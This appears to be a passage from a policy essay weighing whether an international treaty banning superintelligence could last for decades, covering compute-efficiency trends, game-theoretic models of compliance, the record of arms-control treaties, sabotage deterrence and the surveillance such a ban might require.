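| 3 times | 2024 study used in the MIRI draft | 5.7 | 9.8 |
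| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 9 times | 3 times, plus Anthropic's informal estimate for post-training | 2.8 | 4.9 |

The last column matters because nobody would inspect a training run below 10²² FLOP. If efficiency tripled every year, then by about 2035 someone with 16 H100s could, without telling anyone, train a model as capable as Grok 4 in a week.

### Other ways control could weaken

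Computing power is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a given amount of money buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. If that continued for thirty years, the same money would buy about 2,600 times as much, and computing power that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $190. A limit of 16 H100s would then affect anyone with a cheap computer. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by banning research into better AI chips and better ways to make them. But people would still want faster phones and games consoles, and engineers could adapt some of the chips in those devices for AI.

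Hidden chips are a smaller problem over the long run. AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so a secret stockpile from 2026 would be little use by 2050 if its owner could not replace it. Inspectors would mainly need to keep control of the chip factories.

Published or stolen weights, unlike chips, never wear out. The limit on post-training them would be hard to enforce, because 16 unmonitored H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. People can also get more out of an old model without training it, for example by prompting it better.

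Cheaters could also split a training run between many small clusters in different places. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they worked together perfectly, but ordinary internet connections are too slow for the usual training methods. Better methods for decentralised training would remove that obstacle, so the draft also bans research into them.

AI that does AI research may be the most serious problem. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence much, so inspectors could focus on training and worry less about what finished models were doing. A year later, Claude was leading part of Anthropic's research. If people let such models keep working on AI, the models could help find more efficient methods, making the cap ineffective sooner.

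Stopping them would mean checking how people use models that already exist, which Scher and colleagues say would be harder and more intrusive. A request to fix a program that predicts the weather could look very similar to a request to fix one that trains a better AI. The draft would be easier to enforce with the models of 2025 than with those of late 2026, and further delay would probably make enforcement harder still.

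### Why chips alone are not enough

The draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also ban funding, teaching or publishing that research, and officials would supervise research that was risky but still legal. To check compliance, governments would interview AI researchers, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. These checks would clearly restrict people's liberty.

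Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary in this case. Steady progress would gradually make the cap ineffective, and a sudden invention could do so with little warning. The 2024 study attributes a 7.2-fold gain to the transformer alone, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Somebody might also find a completely different approach to AI that needs far less compute, and monitoring data centres would then achieve little.

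A research ban has some advantages. Only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and perhaps a few hundred of them are essential. Most would rather have a legal job than a secret one. The United States has also restricted research before. Under a 1946 law, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone outside the government. If nobody could teach the most advanced methods, much of the practical skill might also disappear as today's researchers retired.

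A ban on AI research would be hard to enforce because ideas are easier to hide than data centres. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. The papers they have already read would still exist. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret programme, but a few people could work on a new kind of AI using ordinary computers. A ban would probably slow progress, but nobody has tested how much it would slow a field this large.

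A fixed cap would last only if efficiency improved very slowly. For a model at 10²⁴ FLOP not to match Grok 4 for thirty years, efficiency could grow by a factor of no more than 500^(1/30), or about 1.23, a year. If the council gradually lowered the cap to 10²² FLOP, efficiency could grow by a factor of about 1.43 a year. Both rates are below the factor of 2.1 that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for larger models, and far below the estimate of Ho and colleagues.

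Chip controls would still be essential, because they would prevent large training runs immediately and make it harder to test new methods in secret. But by most of these estimates, they would hold AI near its 2025 level for only three to fifteen years. Restraint that lasted for decades would also require governments to nearly stop the search for better methods.

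## Would states keep such a treaty for generations?

Even a well-designed treaty lasts only as long as governments want to keep it, and a ban on superintelligence could survive fewer violations than most treaties. When North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, the number of nuclear powers rose to nine, and other governments could still try to prevent a tenth. If one country secretly built a superintelligence, other governments might have no chance to restore the ban, because the system could destroy everyone or give its owner enough power to ignore them.

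Every state capable of a breakout would therefore have to comply every year, even while losing a war or just after electing a leader who had campaigned against the treaty.

### Two games

Whether a government would comply depends partly on whether it thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat, even though both would prefer that neither did. In an assurance game, sometimes called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other, and cheats only if it fears the other will.

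The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Two countries could break a ban, and whichever builds a superintelligence first decides the outcome for both. If the system is safe, its builder gains 100 and the other country loses 100. If it isn't safe, both lose 1,000. If both try to build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

| What happens | Country A's expected payoff if it puts the risk of disaster at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
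|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | +45 | −10 | −120 |
| Both build | −50 | −100 | −200 |
| Only B builds | −145 | −190 | −280 |

At a perceived risk of 5 percent, country A gains by building whether or not B does, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. At 10 percent, it would rather that nobody built, but it would still build if it expected B to. The game changes at about 9.1 percent, so leaders becoming slightly more afraid can be enough to change it, even if the technology and the treaty stay the same.

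*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, gives a general rule for when cheating on a compliant rival is worthwhile. If a government thinks disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the risk of disaster passes 10 percent. If disaster would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be. An American president who dreads a Chinese superintelligence has a strong reason to build one if China is building one, but that dread gives him no reason to break a treaty that China is keeping.

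Greater fear of a race does reduce how much country A needs to trust B. In the example, at a perceived risk of 10 percent, A should keep the treaty only if it is at least 90 percent sure that B will too. At 20 percent, it needs to be only 40 percent sure. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue more generally in *The Manhattan Trap* that the worse a race would be for everyone, the less perfect inspections have to be.

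Muhammad Amir, who studies international security at Deakin University, raises one of the main objections to any pause in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. He writes that a freeze "fails the moment one suspects defection". He is nearly right if governments think the danger is just large enough to make restraint worthwhile, because a small suspicion would then restart the race. But a government that thinks the danger is much larger, say 20 percent, could believe its rival was as likely as not to be cheating and still do better by holding back.

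### What governments would have to believe

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, presents a similar model, in which two countries choose between developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a normal pace and rushing it. A is the value of getting there first, B is the value of coming second, and c is the harm from the dangers that rushing creates for both. A country that doesn't rush while its rival does has a probability x, less than one half, of winning. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than (0.5 − x)(A − B), and an assurance game if c is greater. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, they face a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 24 and an assurance game when it is above 24.

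One of the two countries always builds AGI in this model, so the restraint it describes is closer to pacing than to a lasting ban. But the formula suggests that a treaty's supporters could try to convince leaders that the danger is greater than they think, or make coming second less painful.

Katzke and Futerman think that anyone who accepts the usual argument for racing should see the race as an assurance game. That argument assumes a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, nuclear-armed rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished, and losing control of the system would threaten the country that built it. Even if the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government. A president who understood this would see much less to gain from winning.

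But the same researchers describe a case in which a government builds anyway. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Building therefore looks like the smaller risk. Both governments could reason this way and start a race that neither wanted. To avoid that, each has to fear the technology and also believe that the other fears it.

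The countries might also become unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint with two co-authors from the Future of Life Institute, models a race between a leader and a laggard. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. If the countries are level and the winner takes everything, the formulas imply that mutual restraint is stable once each country considers catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Once that ratio reaches about 8.9, each would stop even if the other kept racing.

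Suppose instead that one country has fallen so far behind that it would win an ordinary race only 12 percent of the time. It would be tempted to cheat on a country that was pausing unless it considered catastrophe about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. The leader loses little by pausing, but its pause gives the laggard its best chance to catch up. A treaty signed by equals in 2032 might still have to bind them in 2082, after one had declined for decades.

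In this model, too, a pause eventually ends with a winner, so the model describes a delay better than a permanent ban. It also treats each country as a single decision-maker that chooses once. Roussel and colleagues point out that American leaders play a different game every four years, in which holding on to office may matter more than the national interest. A century contains 25 presidential terms. A commenter on the August blog post suggested that an ageing leader might also be personally tempted, seeing superintelligence as the difference between dying and living more or less forever.

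### When safety research makes cheating attractive

Inspections and penalties can protect a treaty even when a country would otherwise gain from cheating. Suppose country A puts the risk of disaster at 5 percent, and other countries would impose a penalty of 30 if they caught it before it finished. If they catch it in time with probability q, the expected value of cheating is 45(1 − q) − 30q. This is zero when q is 60 percent, so deterring A requires a better than 60 percent chance of catching it in time.

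Now suppose alignment research goes well and A's estimate of the risk drops to 1 percent. Cheating without getting caught would be worth 89, and inspectors would have to catch A about 75 percent of the time, so progress in safety would make the treaty harder to enforce. If everyone agreed that the risk was gone, they could lift the ban. But before then, one government's scientists might put the risk at 5 percent while everyone else's put it at 20. That government would expect to gain by building, and the others would see it as gambling with everyone's lives.

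Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about safety research. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced system gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, the companies always race. If it is moderate, they may race or keep to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable.

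In this model, faster safety research favours restraint because companies can keep improving their products while they wait. Suppose two racing companies would see their profits grow by 20 percent a year, while keeping pace with safety research would allow 10 percent. If outpacing safety research carried a constant yearly chance of disaster, holding back would pay better for both companies once that chance exceeded 10 percent. If safety research had nearly stalled, the chance would have to be close to 20 percent. Companies would therefore have to fear disaster more to stand still for decades than to keep improving slowly.

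The two results are compatible. Good safety research makes people more willing to wait if it allows steady progress in the meantime. Under a fixed ceiling, it allows no such progress until the ban ends, but it still makes breaking out of the treaty look less dangerous.

### If the race resumes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of what could happen after a treaty collapsed. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, which slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent. Teams also differ in enmity, which measures how bad they consider a rival's success. At maximum enmity, a team considers it as bad as a disaster.

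If two teams have maximum enmity, and dropping all precautions helps as much as the largest possible difference in skill, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when neither team knows its own skill or the other's. It rises to 67 percent when both teams know both skill levels, because closely matched teams know that a small risk could decide the race. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent without this knowledge and 83 percent with it. Halving the enmity between two teams cuts the chance to zero without this knowledge and 42 percent with it.

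Inspections help to sustain a treaty, but they could make the race more dangerous if the treaty failed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secret progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a company can build up a lead before its rival responds. But after decades of inspections, each government would know exactly how close its rivals were, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that this could make a renewed race more reckless. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot agree to stop, so it doesn't show whether inspections are worth that risk. It does suggest that a collapse would be worse if the treaty's members were no longer friendly, or if cheaper computing had added new competitors.

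### Surviving a century

A small yearly chance of failure becomes a large one over a lifetime. If a treaty has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it has about a 61 percent chance of surviving 50 years (0.99⁵⁰) and about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. For a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1 percent.

That 0.1 percent has to be the combined risk from every country that could break out. If ten countries each had a 0.1 percent chance of breaking out each year, independently of the others, the treaty would again have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. Adding a capable country makes the treaty more fragile even if its government is unusually trustworthy.

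The risk would probably not stay constant. The table compares four invented risks. Two are constant, one starts at 2 percent a year and halves every 20 years, and one starts at 0.2 percent a year and doubles every 20 years.

| Yearly risk of failure | Survives 30 years | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 74% | 61% | 37% |
| Constant 0.1% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
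| Starts at 2%, halves every 20 years | 69% | 62% | 57% |
| Starts at 0.2%, doubles every 20 years | 90% | 76% | 17% |

A treaty whose risk of failure falls over time is more likely to fail in its first 30 years than one whose risk rises, but far more likely to last a century. Only a treaty with a falling risk could last forever, because even a small constant risk makes failure certain eventually.

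The risk could fall if a taboo formed, if the skills for making frontier models died out, or if governments built careers and ministries around the treaty. It could rise if better methods and cheaper chips made a breakout quicker, if new countries grew rich enough to attempt one, or if people forgot why they had been afraid. The repeated version of the RAND model suggests that a quicker breakout would be especially damaging. In that version, countries choose again each round and the threat of future retaliation can deter cheating, but the game ends when AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easiest when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. A country that needed only three months to build AGI might finish before the others had agreed on a response, while one that needed fifteen years would risk retaliation throughout.

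Old treaties can also fail less often than new ones even if no treaty grows stronger with age. Suppose half of all treaties have a constant 0.2 percent chance of failing each year and the other half have a constant 5 percent chance. The average chance starts at 2.6 percent. After 50 years, most of the fragile treaties have failed, and the average among the survivors is about 0.6 percent. A ban on superintelligence that had lasted 50 years would deserve more confidence than a new one, but partly because it was probably one of the durable treaties from the start.

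### How arms-control treaties have fared

Governments have signed many treaties to limit weapons, and the results are mixed.

| Treaty | In force | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union secretly broke it from the start |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 to 2002 | The United States withdrew |
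| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988 to 2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| New START | 2011 to 2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best example of restraint that lasted. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine had them. Nearly every country joined the treaty, and in more than 8,000 combined years of membership, only North Korea left and built a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel also built nuclear weapons, but they never joined.

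That is a great success for nuclear policy, but one member has still built nuclear weapons in just over half a century, and three countries outside the treaty have them too. If the technology had been superintelligence, any of the four might have ended the regime. Few countries could try to build superintelligence today, which improves the odds, but a ban would need an even better record than the most successful nuclear treaty.

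The Soviet biological programme shows that a state can breach a treaty in secret. The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a breach, but the convention had no inspectors, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's leaders, later said he had assumed that the Americans had a secret programme too. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969, but people on the Soviet side did not believe it, which is one way an assurance game can fail.

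A ban with inspectors would be harder to break on that scale. But many governments hesitate to accept good inspections, because inspectors might also learn other military secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman summarise, think this explains why arms control is so rare. Inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that the country becomes easier to attack. They work best for weapons that look different from civilian technology and are not spread throughout the economy.

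Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would fit that description, since it would need enormous data centres and nobody would depend on it yet. They concede that better methods could change this. By 2060 armies, hospitals and banks might run on permitted AI, and a forbidden project might fit into an ordinary server room. Inspectors would then need access to places that armies would want to keep secret.

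The three treaties that ended show that the reasons for signing can disappear. The ABM Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither superpower could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. By 2001 the Soviet Union was gone, and President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. He gave the required six months' notice without asking the Senate, which had approved the treaty by a vote of 88 to 2. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles, but China never joined and built many such missiles. When the United States withdrew, American officials cited China's missiles as well as Russian cheating. Countries that had not signed therefore helped to end both treaties.

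New START could not have lasted for generations without a replacement, because it allowed only one extension, of up to five years. Relations between the United States and Russia were too poor to produce a successor in time. A ban on superintelligence would not need a successor if, like the MIRI draft, it had no end date.

By the end of 2026, these five treaties had lasted a combined total of about 184 years, and three had ended. That is a failure rate of about 1.6 percent a year, which would give a treaty about a 20 percent chance of lasting a century. This estimate is only a rough guide, because five cases are too few and people remember these treaties partly because they ran into trouble. The Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and weapons tests on the continent, has held since 1961, but it requires governments to give up much less than a superintelligence ban would.

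The figure is also generous because it counts the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union breached, as a survivor. If that breach and North Korea's exit count as failures, the five treaties failed at a rate of about 4.6 percent a year. At that rate, a ban would have about a one-in-four chance of lasting even 30 years.

The best reason to expect a superintelligence ban to do better than these treaties is that a superintelligence might kill its owner, a danger that missiles and the other weapons they covered did not pose. But this only helps if leaders believe in the danger for as long as the treaty lasts.

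### Sharing the benefits

A treaty can reward members for staying. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty were promised help with nuclear power, and many built reactors. Members of an AI treaty could similarly share medical software, chips and access to the best permitted models. If losing these benefits added 15 to the penalty in the earlier example, inspectors would need to catch a cheat 50 percent of the time instead of 60.

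Governments could also promise to share the benefits of superintelligence if they ever agreed to build it, which would narrow the gap between winning and losing. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, if the winner's advantage falls by 30 percent, two evenly matched countries need to consider catastrophe only about 0.8 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 1.6 times. But a promise to share something that might not exist for a century is hard to believe, and a country that broke the treaty and built superintelligence first could ignore the promise.

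*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more optimistic about how much states value what they already have. It assumes that beating all rivals would be worth at most 1.5 times what a powerful country has under an agreement, because a government whose country is already secure gains less from each further conquest. It also assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without coordination. If losing the race would leave a country with nothing, cheating is worthwhile only when 1.5 × 0.9 × p is greater than 1, where p is its chance of winning, so p must be above about 74 percent. Few governments could be that sure of winning, but one that had secretly worked for ten years might be. A country with little to lose under the agreement would also accept worse odds.

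Rewards may give countries less reason to stay in a treaty as it ages, because once a country has the weights of a permitted model and the chips to run it, the other members can't easily take them back.

### Sanctions

Sanctions did not stop North Korea, and they might come too late to stop a breakout that needed only three months. They could do much more good against a project that needed ten years and imported chips.

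Trade restrictions would also do little to restrain the United States and China, the countries most able to break out of the treaty. They are the two largest economies, and neither could be cut off without enormous cost to everyone else. American controls on advanced chips hurt Chinese AI companies, but Amir points out that a Chinese manufacturer was soon making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones. Trade restrictions may still keep a third country in line if Washington and Beijing agree.

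### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose threatening a rival's project directly. They think a moratorium would be ineffective, because armies want many of the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They expect countries to hold back because rivals would sabotage any bid for superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war.

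Sabotage could begin with spying and secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, a government could attack the data centre's power supply and eventually bomb the data centre itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites precedents including Allied sabotage of the Nazi nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and has the means to stop it.

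The threat has an advantage over sanctions because it could take effect before a system is finished. It also doesn't require trust, since a country in a prisoner's dilemma that would cheat on a treaty might still hold back if it expected its project to fail.

But the precedents are discouraging. The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran installed thousands more. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq moved its nuclear work into a larger secret programme. Both attacks delayed the nuclear work but didn't change what the government wanted. An AI developer could recover even faster if it kept a copy of the model's weights elsewhere.

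Rehman and two RAND colleagues call the proposal's threats "unilateral and coercive", according to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The essay replies that the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage would be self-defence. It also concedes that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. A government whose data centre had just been blown up would probably call the attack an act of war rather than self-defence. A treaty could help by establishing in advance which projects were forbidden, so that everyone knew what would provoke an attack.

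MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies another requirement, which is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before it leads to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether rivals can see enough for deterrence to work. A better training method may exist only in a few people's heads, which would make it harder to detect than a missile launch.

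Poor visibility could also lead governments to attack innocent projects. Suppose a breakout happens in one year out of a hundred, and spies detect 90 percent of breakouts but also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the other years. There would be roughly five false alarms in a century, and about 85 percent of all alarms would be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would start several crises without cause, but waiting for proof might leave it too late to stop a real breakout.

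If both sides protected their data centres against cyberattacks, the only options left might be bombing or doing nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think this would make deterrence dangerously unstable. They prefer cooperation, which can reduce the risk of war.

Hendrycks and his colleagues write that the standoff "is not meant to persist for decades". They want it to allow time for a more careful route to advanced AI, so it would not be a durable restraint even if it worked as planned. Maintaining it for a century would mean accepting a risk of both war and breakout every year. The targets would also become harder to find if a dangerous project could one day fit in a rented office.

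## Would enforcement require mass surveillance or a world government?

If somebody could build a superintelligence in a rented office, a government trying to prevent this might have to watch every office in the country and rely on other governments to do the same. Some critics therefore think a long halt would either fail or turn the world into a police state.

### From a pause to a police state

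Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, made this argument in 2023. He put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 percent, defining such a pause as legal restrictions with no fixed or predictable end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He defined advanced AI as AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of thought. The range is his personal judgement. An eleven-year delay would also satisfy his definition, so he was not estimating the chance of durable restraint.

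His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A country that built advanced AI while others paused could become extremely rich, perhaps richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, which offer a much smaller reward.
2. Building it will become cheap. Barnett thinks developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, based on an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. That cost about $1 million in 2023, and the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945.
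3. Better methods come mostly from small experiments and published papers, so stopping them means policing what people normally regard as free speech.
4. Once one group has trained such a system, others can copy it, and it may run on a home computer. A brain, after all, needs only 12 watts.
5. So the ban could last more than a few decades only under a worldwide authority that can overrule governments and watch individuals. Setting one up might mean war with countries that refuse to join.

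Barnett calls the conclusion uncertain because nobody knows how well people can coordinate. He says readers can take it either as a reason to think a long pause is impossible or as a measure of how bad a successful one would be. He thinks the damage could outlast the pause, just as East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification. He would accept a police state to avert a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he thought the evidence was far too weak to show that one was imminent.

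The prediction about cost is his strongest point. The 10²⁴ FLOP he mentions is also the upper limit in the MIRI draft treaty, so if developers matched the brain's efficiency, they could train human-level AI without exceeding that limit. But computing became cheap because companies spent heavily to make it so, and a ban could reduce that spending.

The last step is weaker. Some of Barnett's critics replied that people would sooner give up on a pause than live under constant surveillance. If they are right, both a police state and durable restraint are less likely. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, whose governments would not need their consent.

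Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, also argued against a pause in 2023. She doubts that governments would agree to a worldwide one. If they did, she thinks the system for enforcing it would make a permanent global tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe, unacceptably likely. She leaves most of the argument for this to Barnett and concentrates on what would happen if only some countries paused. Illegal laboratories in those countries could rent computers abroad, the least careful researchers could move to countries without a pause, and governments that had paused might be tempted to attack those that had not. Each problem would give the pausing countries a reason to extend their control beyond their borders.

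### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, at least a few hundred would probably have destroyed a city this way, and no government could have confiscated all the glass.

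The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade.

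Bostrom concludes that protection against black balls in general would take both preventive policing and stronger global governance. States would have to monitor people closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance would have to be strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons not to. Policing matters most when a weapon is cheap, and governance when only powerful states or companies can do the damage.

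In a footnote, he puts a race to superintelligence in the group that calls for governance. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to somebody more reckless. So as long as superintelligence needs an enormous data centre, his framework mainly supports agreements between states. If superintelligence became cheap to build, governments might need to police individuals too. They would have more people to stop than in the nuclear example, where only somebody who wants to destroy a city would set off a bomb, because even a well-meaning person could build a lethal AI believing it was safe.

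Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far policing could go, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software examines the recordings, and officers send a drone or the police if something looks suspicious. Barnett quotes this passage to illustrate how a government might enforce a long pause.

Bostrom does not recommend mass surveillance or a world government. He considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says it gives people a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but he does not judge whether that reason outweighs the dangers. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Bostrom also presents stronger policing and governance as a way to make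 further research safe, whereas Barnett discusses using them to stop research. Bostrom thinks that ending all technological progress would itself be an existential catastrophe, but he supports giving up especially dangerous lines of work.

Bostrom's summary says that a general defence against inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions with ordinary materials would need real-time surveillance of the whole world. A comment on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that people often misread Bostrom, but is itself too narrow in claiming that he calls mass surveillance necessary only for a germ that could kill billions after a single release.

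Bostrom's point about timing makes the decision harder to put off. A surveillance system takes years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Governments might therefore have to build the system early and leave it on standby, which he admits would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". A government that expected home computers to become dangerous by 2050 would have reason to start building by 2040, and every later government would inherit the ability to turn the system on.

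### Muddling along

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied nuclear power and geoengineering for AI Impacts, thinks this debate overlooks the possibility that regulation could stall AI while the rest of society carries on as normal. This happened to nuclear power in the United States, where companies started almost no new reactors for decades after 1978. Someone who heard that forecast in 1978 might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state.

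He also doubts that the work would move abroad. Inventors in any one industry tend to gather in a few cities, and when regulation breaks up such a cluster, it seldom re-forms in another country. States that flout international rules are usually better at copying technology than at inventing it. If AI became a poor career and a bad investment, money and talent would go into other fields, and methods would improve much more slowly than Barnett assumes.

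Heninger also does not think a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation. Any institution that survives for centuries has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping, and a police state would not maintain itself once even its own elite had stopped believing in it.

Heninger and Barnett disagree less than they seem to. Most of Heninger's examples have lasted about fifty years, and he says they are weak evidence about a thousand. A fifty-year pause would comfortably count as durable restraint, and according to Heninger, Barnett accepts that existing institutions might manage one by gradually tightening regulation.

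The historical cases are still an imperfect guide, because most of those restraints let somebody keep using the technology, and a ban on superintelligence could not. Heninger's distinction between inventing and copying also helps less with AI than with reactors, because researchers have already published many of the methods and a rogue state could start by copying them.

### Three levels of intrusion

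"Surveillance" can mean anything from cameras in data centres to microphones around everyone's necks. The table ranks three kinds of enforcement from least to most intrusive.

| What officials control | Whom it affects | Closest precedent | When it would stop being enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres and chip plants | Owners, staff and some customers | International inspection of nuclear sites | Better methods let people train dangerous models on small clusters |
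| AI research and publication | Thousands or tens of thousands of specialists | American secrecy rules on nuclear weapons | Known methods become good enough for home computers, or AI can do the research for anyone |
| Personal devices | Almost everyone | Surveillance in police states | People can hide a dangerous system from the monitors |

Inspecting data centres is close to ordinary industrial regulation. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras, and it is not a world government. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Chip production is also concentrated in a few places. Scher and colleagues say in the MIRI draft that most AI chips come from a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run, and that two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory the chips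 need. None of this requires searching anyone's home. Customers could still lose some privacy when inspectors rerun samples of a data centre's work, so Scher and colleagues call for methods that reveal as little as possible.

Research controls would affect fewer people than a data-centre outage, but would intrude much further into their lives. Under the draft, an engineer who left a Californian AI company in 2031 might have to explain her new work to a Chinese official in 2045, perhaps with an American official in the room. Governments could make this less coercive by paying researchers to do other work. From 1994 an international centre funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists, to give them less reason to sell their skills.

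Restrictions on publication would also make it harder for the public to judge the ban. In 1979 the American government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the secrecy rules violate the right to free speech. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that letting a few experts put subjects off-limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on unchallenged. Citizens in 2060 could have a similar complaint if only officials whose jobs depended on the ban were allowed to study whether superintelligence was still dangerous.

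Monitoring personal devices would be far worse, and even Scher and colleagues reject it. If software monitored five billion computers and phones and wrongly flagged each one only once in a million days, it would still produce 5,000 false alarms a day, any of which could send police to an innocent person's home.

How soon a government might be tempted to try mass surveillance depends mostly on research. A gaming computer with a fifth of the speed of an H100 could do about 6 × 10²¹ operations in a year, and training Grok 4 took roughly 80,000 times as many. If training efficiency tripled annually, then after about ten years that computer could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in a year. If efficiency grew 1.2-fold a year, reaching that point would take about 62 years, so a slowdown in research could delay it by decades. A superintelligence would presumably take longer than a model like Grok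 4 to reach people's homes.

Restricting several thousand specialists may therefore spare everyone else from surveillance. Barnett would object that halting the spread of ideas already requires global policing. Scher and colleagues accept a narrower form of that policing. Their position is easier to defend while AI research needs rare skills, but AI was already doing some of that research in 2026. If models with published weights could do the same on a home computer, officials could no longer rely on a list of human researchers to know whom to watch.

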